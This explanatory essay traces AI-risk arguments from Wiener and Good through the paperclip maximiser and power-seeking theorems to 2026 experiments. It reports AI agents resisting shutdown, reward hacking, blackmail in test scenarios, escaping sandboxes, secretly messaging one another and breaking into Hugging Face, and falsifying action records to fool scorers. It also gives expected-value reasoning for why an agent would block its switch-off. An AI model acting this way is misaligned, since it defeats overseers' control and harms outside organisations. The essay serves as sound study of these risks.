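Wiener's modern examples were a bottle factory and a war. If someone programs the factory for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight by playing war games may win on points but sacrifice the country if the game's rules differ from what the country wants. Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene in time need to make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

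Wiener's contribution was to combine two ideas, that a machine's goal can be badly specified and that a machine can be too fast to stop. Harm requires both, since an owner who notices the unsold bottles in time can correct the goal, and a machine too fast to stop does no harm if its goal is right. Wiener mentioned Butler and thought that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer. The fairy tales may have influenced Wiener less, since he could have reached the same conclusion from the draughts programs and used the tales only to explain it.

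### Good's intelligence explosion

The bottle factory bankrupts its owner but does not endanger the world, because people can still switch it off. To threaten humanity, a machine with a bad goal would also have to be more capable than the people trying to stop it.

Alan Turing raised this possibility in a 1951 warning quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). He suggested that people might keep control by cutting the electricity when necessary, but that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken wartime codes with Turing, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could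 design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

I. J. Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition.

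Whether the process explodes depends on how much each redesign adds compared with the one before. Suppose the first adds 10 points to a machine's ability and each later one adds 80 per cent as much as its predecessor. The total gain then never exceeds 50 points. If the figure is 110 per cent instead, the total gain passes 11,000 points after 50 redesigns. Good's definition does not show which case is realistic. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely. He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

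*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it. A machine that scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years is growing exponentially, but counting doublings instead gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is steady growth. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from one of speed. A machine that runs a thousand times faster can finish a year's reasoning in about nine hours without reasoning any better. These objections make the word "explosion" less precise, but a machine that did a year's work overnight could still be very hard to control, however its intelligence was scored.

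Good's forecasts were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not before the end of the century, in a passage reproduced on organism.earth. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion in sixty years. That is strong evidence against Good's dates but weaker evidence against his mechanism, which starts only when machines are better than people at designing machines. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, so the record up to 2025 is a poor guide to what happens next.

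Novelists explored the consequences too. Good complained that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and wrote that it "is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a computer built during an arms race takes control of the planet. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines*, a 1991 article published by the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, used the novel as a plausible scenario. According to Muehlhauser, Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) anticipated the risk even more closely. Its self-improving program acquires resources, protects itself and fakes its own death to grow in secret. However, he describes the plot in terms that researchers adopted decades later, and a reader in 1977 might not have drawn a general principle from it.

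### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known example of a machine with a bad goal comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes it in only a few sentences. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning programmers have made a mistake in its goal system, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the goal suits the example because nobody is likely to choose it and it carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war.

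Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. People can build a machine that is far more capable than they are.
2. Such a machine could have almost any final goal.
3. Its makers might give it a goal that leaves out things people need.
4. For very many goals, it would help the machine to gain resources, keep running and prevent anyone from changing its goal.
5. The machine could overcome people's efforts to stop it.
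6. People need some of the same resources to live.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, notes that people can try out the idea in the video game *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player pursues the machine's goal. The fourth premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a detailed case for it in 2008, and Bostrom gave both ideas their present names in 2012.

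Bostrom had already explained in 2003 why a machine might resist a change of goal. An agent judges each option by its current goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, switching to staples would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so the agent has a reason to refuse. For the same reason, a friendly machine would stay friendly. Bostrom therefore thought the choice of the first goal was extremely important. He recommended building superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible, because it might protect people from other dangers. Someone can therefore accept the paperclip argument without concluding that people should slow down.

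The last premise means that an AI could be dangerous without malice. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that AI systems competing with people for scarce resources were a more plausible danger than science fiction's resentful robots. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* extends the argument to more worthwhile goals than making paperclips. A machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn all available matter into computers. One told to increase the number of smiles might rearrange people's faces.

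The argument depends largely on the goal of making "as many as possible". Norton's diagnosis of the infinite helicopter rotor is a good reason to ask what happens without that extreme. A machine with the goal of making only a million paperclips seems to have no use for the rest of the planet. Bostrom later replied in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it might keep using resources to become more certain that it had counted correctly. This reply holds for an agent that values every tiny increase in certainty, but not for one that stops when it reaches 99 per cent certainty.

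### When an agent would prevent its own shutdown

A small calculation shows why an agent might resist being switched off without any fear of death. Suppose an agent scores 100 if it keeps running and 0 if someone switches it off. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone will. The agent can prevent this for certain, at a cost of 5 points. Its expected scores are:

allow the switch-off: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

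prevent the switch-off: 100 − 5 = 95

An agent that always picks the higher expected score will prevent the switch-off. This is true whatever the 100 points are for, whether paperclips or cancer research, but it depends on the other numbers. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

| Changed assumption | Allow | Prevent | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 95 | Prevent |
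| The chance of a switch-off is 3 per cent | 97 | 95 | Allow |
| Prevention costs 35 | 70 | 65 | Allow |
| The agent scores 90 when switched off | 97 | 95 | Allow |
| Trying to prevent it carries a 40 per cent chance of being switched off anyway | 70 | 55 | Allow |
| People switch it off only when running on would score −50 | 70 | 50 | Allow |

In the fourth row, designers can choose the score for being switched off, but if they set it above 100, the agent gains by getting itself switched off and may misbehave to bring that about. The fifth row requires people to be able to catch a machine that may be cleverer than they are.

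In the last row, the agent treats people's attempts to use the switch as information. People reach for it in the 30 per cent of cases where the agent is about to do damage, so stopping them from using it yields 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 − 5 = 50. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). An agent that is unsure what people want, and thinks they know better, has a reason to let them switch it off. That reason weakens if the agent becomes confident about what they want or comes to think they often make mistakes.

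All six rows assume an agent that calculates expected scores and acts on them. Researchers have begun to run experiments to test whether real AI systems behave like this.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a form of instrumental convergence for Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical worlds with a finite number of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward possible.

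Suppose an agent is rewarded only for the final state it reaches. It can switch itself off, which is one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the largest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy is to stay on. These counts are the same whatever the four rewards are, because they depend only on the number of final states available through each choice.

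The theorems extend this argument to much more complicated worlds. Roughly, if one action keeps open a copy of every option another action offers, plus others, then for most ways of arranging the rewards, the narrower action is not the better choice. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. States with more options tend to have more power, and being switched off usually leaves an agent very few options.

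The proofs require a symmetry in the agent's choices, so that rearranging the rewards turns one set of options into part of the other. The results about final outcomes also require the agent to care enough about the distant future. The basic model assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in.

The theorems are correct, but they do not establish how a trained system will behave. "Most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, and designers do not choose one at random. In the example, they could give the largest reward to "off". Training with a reward also does not necessarily produce an optimal policy for that reward, or a system whose goal is to obtain it. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many non-optimal decision-makers, provided that someone could easily redirect them towards different goals. Applying this result to trained systems still requires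 showing that training selects among those goals in a way that favours power. Turner has warned against treating the 2021 theorems as evidence about what trained systems will do.

### Objections to the paperclip argument

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon attack the argument's logic in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They say the claim that machines will surpass people and escape control relies on general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes thinking about which goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving a given goal. The conclusion does not follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between premises, and Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false if the meaning stays the same. A generally intelligent machine might consider its paperclip goal and drop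 it, while a merely instrumental one might never surpass people in the way the argument requires. They accept that a badly designed instrumental machine could still do a lot of damage.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in 2021 that the standard argument still holds despite this distinction. The best version of his reply is that instrumental intelligence, if broad enough, is sufficient for both premises. A machine that was better than people at science, persuasion and breaking into computers could defeat them without questioning its goal. It could also understand ethics perfectly well, perhaps to predict people, without being motivated by it. People usually reconsider a goal by appealing to something else they care about, but a machine with a single final goal would have nothing else to appeal to.

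This reply holds up well for a pure paperclip maximiser but less well for systems without a single clear goal. Bostrom conceded that people have many competing drives and perhaps no top goal, so his argument about keeping a goal need not apply to them. He limited it to machines with a definite, explicitly stated goal, and advised designers to build superintelligence that way. Developers train today's language models on enormous amounts of text and feedback without writing a final goal into them. Such a system might have several conflicting tendencies, and reflection could change which of them wins. Müller and Cannon are right that this possibility deserves attention, but the change might not be for the better.

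Critics also say that a superintelligent machine would understand what its makers meant. This is a good objection to Wiener's comparison to magic that follows instructions literally, since language models often infer what someone wants from a vague request. But the apprentice's broom would be just as dangerous if it understood that the boy wanted it to stop and kept carrying water anyway. Designers have to make a machine act on what people mean as well as understand it.

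### Gradual disempowerment

In the paperclip case, one machine quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route in which no single system needs to rebel, seek power or even have an unusual goal. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, fight, pay taxes, buy things and pass on ideas. If AI systems do these things better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

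Suppose that a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would hurt it badly, so it has to listen to workers. If AI systems replace most workers and wages provide only 10 per cent of its revenue, the same strike costs it little. People may still be able to vote, but the government depends on them less. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the changes to reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence laws, and governments may favour those companies because they pay most of the taxes.

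This is much closer to Butler's letter and Forster's "The Machine Stops" than to *R.U.R.* Cade also described part of the mechanism in 1966, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. A country gets worse decisions from its intelligent machine if it restricts what the machine may know, but hands over control if it doesn't. Cade expected rivalry to push major nations towards "mechanical ministers", because those that accepted them would dominate those that refused.

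The argument does not depend on the orthogonality thesis, so Müller and Cannon's objection mostly does not apply to it. It assumes instead that AI will replace people in nearly every role that gives them influence, that those who hold back will lose out to competitors, and that people will fail to agree on limits.

The last of these is open to doubt. If AI systems really obey their users, people could ask them to warn when their users are losing influence and to help them recover it. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that each system may serve its user faithfully while competition between users leads to a result none of them wants. Governments have limited competition before, for example by banning child labour, but they did so while still depending heavily on their citizens.

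Even a large loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never reverse it. A government could use Butler's test to help check whether a loss is reversible, by running one ministry for a month without its AI systems and seeing which decisions its staff could still make.

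## Testing imagined AI dangers on real systems

When Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in 2003, nobody could build one and watch what it did. Researchers can now test AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. They give an agent a goal and an opportunity to misbehave, then count how often it does. These counts can show that an imagined behaviour happens, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use, and they do not establish the probability of extinction.

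### From a story to a test

The prediction that machines will resist being switched off is too vague to test, because almost any problem during a shutdown might count as resistance. To make it testable, researchers have to name the behaviour they expect, build a situation in which an agent can do it or not, choose a comparison, and state in advance what result would count against the prediction.

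Suppose an agent has to sort 1,000 files and sees a message that its computer will shut down after file 500. The agent can change the shutdown setting, but its instructions forbid this. According to the idea of instrumental convergence, it has a reason to change the setting anyway, because it cannot finish the job once the computer is off. The comparison task is identical except that the shutdown comes after file 1,000, when the job is done.

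If agents change the setting in 40 of 200 runs when the shutdown would interrupt the job, and in 4 of 200 when it would not, the prediction holds. If the counts are 40 and 38, the agents are interfering for some other reason, perhaps because they change any setting they can reach. A researcher who tested only the runs where shutdown would interrupt the job would see apparent resistance in 40 of them and might think the theory confirmed.

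If no agent interferes in 200 runs, the test would refute a claim that agents usually resist. Agents might still resist occasionally, because the true rate could still be about 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 cases in a million runs.

### Cheating on a test that nobody can pass honestly

Wiener imagined a war machine that won its games on points but lost the country. AI researchers call the modern version of this problem reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score by exploiting flaws in its grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn it from one another.

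Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as described. Agents could fail the faulty test or report it, but they could pass it only by cheating. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, the comparisons and the range of results that each hypothesis predicted.

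Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Two explanations are likely, and Vaid found support for both. Agents may take the record as permission to cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had no cheat to copy. The record also shows them a method that works. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Rejecting a cheat therefore gave only partial protection if other agents could still read it.

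Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

The experiments are strong but narrow. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about four-fifths of the roughly 20,000 agents ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Behaviour also differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

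### Blackmail and sabotage in invented companies

Anthropic's best-known test puts a model's goal in conflict with its ethics. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 played an AI system that monitored email at an invented company. An executive was about to shut the system down, and it found evidence in his inbox that he was having an affair. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models across the industry sometimes chose blackmail or other serious misconduct in such situations.

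*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models misbehaving in three tests, where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across the tests. After training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, it still did so 15 per cent of the time. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

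The behaviour matches the prediction that an agent will resist shutdown or harm people when this helps it achieve its goal. But the designers built the temptation into the scenarios, much as Asimov chose the strength of Speedy's Third Law, and real assistants seldom find a compromising email just before a shutdown. The 22 per cent rate therefore applies only to these scenarios and cannot be used to estimate how many office assistants will blackmail someone.

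A low score can also mislead if developers have trained the model on something close to the test, because the test then no longer measures how the model behaves in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios like those in the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

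### Using what lies outside the sandbox

Developers often confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misaligned behaviour much less often than earlier models did.

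Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had improved at finding security flaws but was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. This counts against the idea that more capable systems inevitably misbehave more, though instrumental convergence does not strictly require that idea, since training can change an agent's goals. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent.

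### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two separate cases in which its models left their sandboxes during internal tests.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the milder case. A model built to work for long periods was competing in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the contest's rules called for a public posting. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted publicly. OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring and later restored limited access.

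The other was far more serious. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents stuck on these unsolved tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They used security flaws to reach the internet and then entered Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained some private data. Separately, they gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging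 messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored the test, rather than to steal the test's answers as OpenAI had first suggested. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

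These reports are good evidence that the incident happened and of what the agents did, because OpenAI admitted embarrassing facts and the investigators saw over a thousand transcripts. The causes are less certain. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. It later found that such attacks could be more than a hundred times rarer when a model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but companies also need to test models without those protections.

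Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In another case, AISI accidentally set a model an impossible task, and the model tried to break into the institute's testing systems from outside. A security alert caught the attempt, which did no damage.

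### What the older thought experiments missed

Wiener compared dangerous machines to magic that grants wishes literally. His comparison suits a program from about a decade ago that OpenAI has described. In a boat-racing game, the program circled to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race, and nothing suggests that it understood what a race was.

The agents of 2026 understood much more. Vaid's agents had clear instructions that forbade the cheat. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent noted that its actions were "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents generally knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. This supports the distinction between understanding what people want and acting on it. A stronger tendency to stop might have prevented the attack, but better language skills would not have.

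The paperclip maximiser also pursues one fixed goal, regardless of who is watching or what it is called. Real models behave differently in different surroundings, which makes it hard to describe them as having a single final goal. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When Vaid changed one word in a shared record from "rejected" to "accepted", the same model became much more likely to cheat.

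Older stories seldom showed agents influencing one another, which mattered a great deal in the attack. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another sent it the word "GO". Some agents refused to join. One wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not take part. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in.

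The attack only partly fits instrumental convergence. Agents with different tasks sought the same useful things, including access, information and other people's credentials. But some also ran experiments likely to end their own runs or ruin their scores, because the results would help the group. An agent that cared only about its own task would have had little reason to do this unless the task was already lost. OpenAI says some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks altogether.

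The agents also did not seek control of the world. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents in their data showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, but whenever an agent gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Anthropic similarly found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, and it attributed the problems it did find to attempts to finish the user's task. An agent with a narrow aim can still carry out a large break-in, as happened at Hugging Face, but that is not evidence that today's systems have lasting ambitions of their own.

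### Models that have read the stories

The older writers also did not foresee that developers would train language models on their work. The enormous collections of text used for training include *R.U.R.*, scripts of films about murderous computers and papers on the paperclip maximiser. A model that resists shutdown in a test may be reasoning from a goal or continuing a kind of story that is common in its training text.

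Kutasov and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for much of the blackmail. They believe Claude treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it has read about how AI behaves. To test this, they trained a model on new stories about AI systems that act well. None of the stories was written to address blackmail, but the model's rate of misbehaviour fell. In a larger experiment, training on such stories and on documents about Claude's intended character reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

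This evidence does not fully support The Next Web's headline. Good stories improved the model's behaviour, but Anthropic did not show that evil ones had caused the blackmail. Good stories could have helped even if the blackmail had another cause.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to a direct test. They trained language models from scratch on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then for a shorter stage on better material, and changed only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

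Each model then answered thousands of questions that described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Some questions matched situations in the invented documents, while Tice and colleagues deliberately kept the situations in other questions out of the documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Text about AI in training | Matched questions | Held-back questions |
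|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI text removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Filtering out discussion of AI made misaligned choices less common, which is fair evidence that ordinary writing about AI affects how these models answer. The result does not isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter also removed news, research and everyday conversation about AI.

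The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is weaker. The model was trained on an average of about 2,800 documents per matched question in which an AI chose the misaligned action, but its rate of misaligned choices on those questions rose by only 6 points, from 45 to 51 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so both figures could partly reflect a model with no clear preference. On the held-back questions, the rate did not rise. After the usual further training in helpfulness and safety, the model trained on documents about bad AI throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, though adding such documents only late in training could have a lasting bad effect.

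The benefit of good examples is much clearer. It carried over to situations the documents had not described and lasted through further training. After that training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

Tice and colleagues also tried long stories with admirable AI characters, but these worked much worse than short documents about specific high-stakes choices. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, though the two groups used different stories and very different models. Tice and colleagues think their stories may have contained too much plot and scenery, or their models may have been too small to apply the lessons elsewhere.

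Tice and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which were far behind the best systems of 2026. The models answered two-choice questions and took no actions. The researchers could afford only one training run for each kind of text, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Finn (2026) writes in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* that stories about what AI might be shape what it becomes. The experiments support the more modest claim that text about AI can shift a model's choices, and that relevant good examples shift them most.

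### Models that suspect a test

Models may also behave differently because they think someone is testing them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that agents often reasoned about how to satisfy the scorer, and some had read the paper describing the test. Those agents knew they were taking a hacking test. The problem is harder when a model suspects that an ordinary-looking task is a hidden test of its conduct. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and O'Rahilly and Kaviani discuss it in relation to their weakened sandboxes.

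Such suspicion would weaken any comparison between newer and older models. A newer model may stay in its sandbox more often because it has become more trustworthy, because it suspects a trap, or both. Researchers could compare runs in which a model voices suspicion with runs in which it does not, but a model can be suspicious without saying so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the chance that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

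Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI described a similar mistake, in which a target's invented name matched that of a real website. Its model attacked the real site, believing it was part of the exercise.

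These tests can understate or overstate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual if it treats the scenario as a test of its conduct and worse if it treats the scenario as unreal.

### If the behaviour is imitation

A small calculation shows how much imitation could weaken a test. Take the theory that capable agents resist interference because this helps them reach their goals, and suppose that someone thinks it equally likely to be true or false. The other numbers are invented too. If the theory is true, an agent has an 80 per cent chance of misbehaving in the test, and if it is false, a 10 per cent chance. After seeing the agent misbehave, this person should be fairly confident:

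0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = 89 per cent

Now suppose that the agent has read hundreds of stories about machines that fight for survival. It might act out the part even if the theory is false, so the chances become 90 and 60 per cent:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent

The same misbehaviour is now much weaker evidence for the theory, because a thought experiment that suggested the test and also entered the training data may have helped to cause the misbehaviour.

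A break-in by an AI agent does the same harm whether the agent was imitating fiction or pursuing a goal. Imitation may be the more worrying explanation in some settings, since a system with no lasting goal of gaining power could still seek it whenever a situation resembled a thriller. The cause matters for prevention, however. If stories are responsible, developers can add better ones, and should expect trouble mainly in situations that resemble the old plots. If the system is pursuing a goal, trouble should also appear in situations that no story describes, and removing the stories would not stop it.

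Imitation of fiction explains some findings better than others. The blackmail test reads like a screenplay, with an affair, a threatened machine and a deadline. Vaid's agents were given a programming exercise with one wrong answer, which doesn't resemble fiction, and they cheated far more after seeing a teammate cheat. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had evidence that training had rewarded cheating. These two findings are therefore better evidence than the blackmail test for Wiener's worry that a machine will pursue a badly chosen score, although models' training data also includes plenty about reward hacking.

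A better experiment would be to train a capable model on text without any discussion of AI, then give it an impossible task and a way to cheat. If it cheated as often as a model whose training text included such discussion, stories about AI could not be the main cause of the cheating. The models that Tice and colleagues built were not capable enough for this experiment, and training a larger one from scratch would cost much more.

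## How vivid scenarios distort estimates of probability

Researchers can run an AI agent hundreds of times and count how often it misbehaves, but they can't run repeated trials of a disaster on the scale of extinction. To estimate its probability, they have to combine judgements about separate steps and causes, which people often do badly, especially when the steps make a good story.

In the invented famine, a company sells an engineered bacterium, most of the world's cereals come to depend on it, a virus that kills it appears, the virus spreads before anyone can stop it, and exporting countries stop selling grain. Suppose each step has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. Each is likely, but the chance of the whole sequence is only about one in three:

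0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33 per cent

Adding a sixth step can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged, although it may make the story more convincing.

There may also be other ways for the harvest to fail. If three mutually exclusive routes to a world famine each have a 5 per cent chance, their combined chance is 15 per cent, even though none of them looks very alarming alone.

A person can overrate one route and underrate the total at the same time. Suppose the bacterium route has a 2 per cent chance and twenty duller routes have 1 per cent each. If they are all mutually exclusive, the total is 22 per cent. A reader who has just finished the story about Marta's barn might give the bacterium 10 per cent and the other routes 5 per cent combined. She has overrated the vivid route fivefold, but her total of 15 per cent is still too low. If a critic persuades her to lower the bacterium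 to 2 per cent, her total falls to 7 per cent, which is even less accurate.

### When detail makes an event seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations are suspended. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

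In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. They found this pattern among 245 Canadian students, who gave a 2.2 per cent chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but 3.1 per cent to a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood.

No forecaster in Istanbul saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. A more charitable explanation is that the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a plausible cause that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group's estimate may have been too low, and the scenario helped the second group identify a risk. The experiment cannot show which estimate was better, and neither event happened in 1983.

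This explanation does not work when people compare both events directly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about Mr F., who had been picked at random from a health survey of men. The students had to say whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55, and 58 per cent chose the second. Misunderstanding the word "probable" does not fully explain the error either. In another test, students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it came up in rolls of a die. About two-thirds chose a sequence that contained a shorter option in full, and the proportion was much the same whether the money was real or hypothetical.

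Asking for counts instead of percentages can make people much less likely to commit the error of rating a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts. When students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group a higher figure. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent did so. This fell to 11 per cent among students who first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55. Someone judging the famine could similarly imagine 1,000 possible futures and count those in which each step happens. This would make that error harder to make, but it would not provide evidence of how common any step is.

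Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the other group did, though they had learned nothing new about the voters. Carroll attributed the result to availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

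### Unpacking an event into parts

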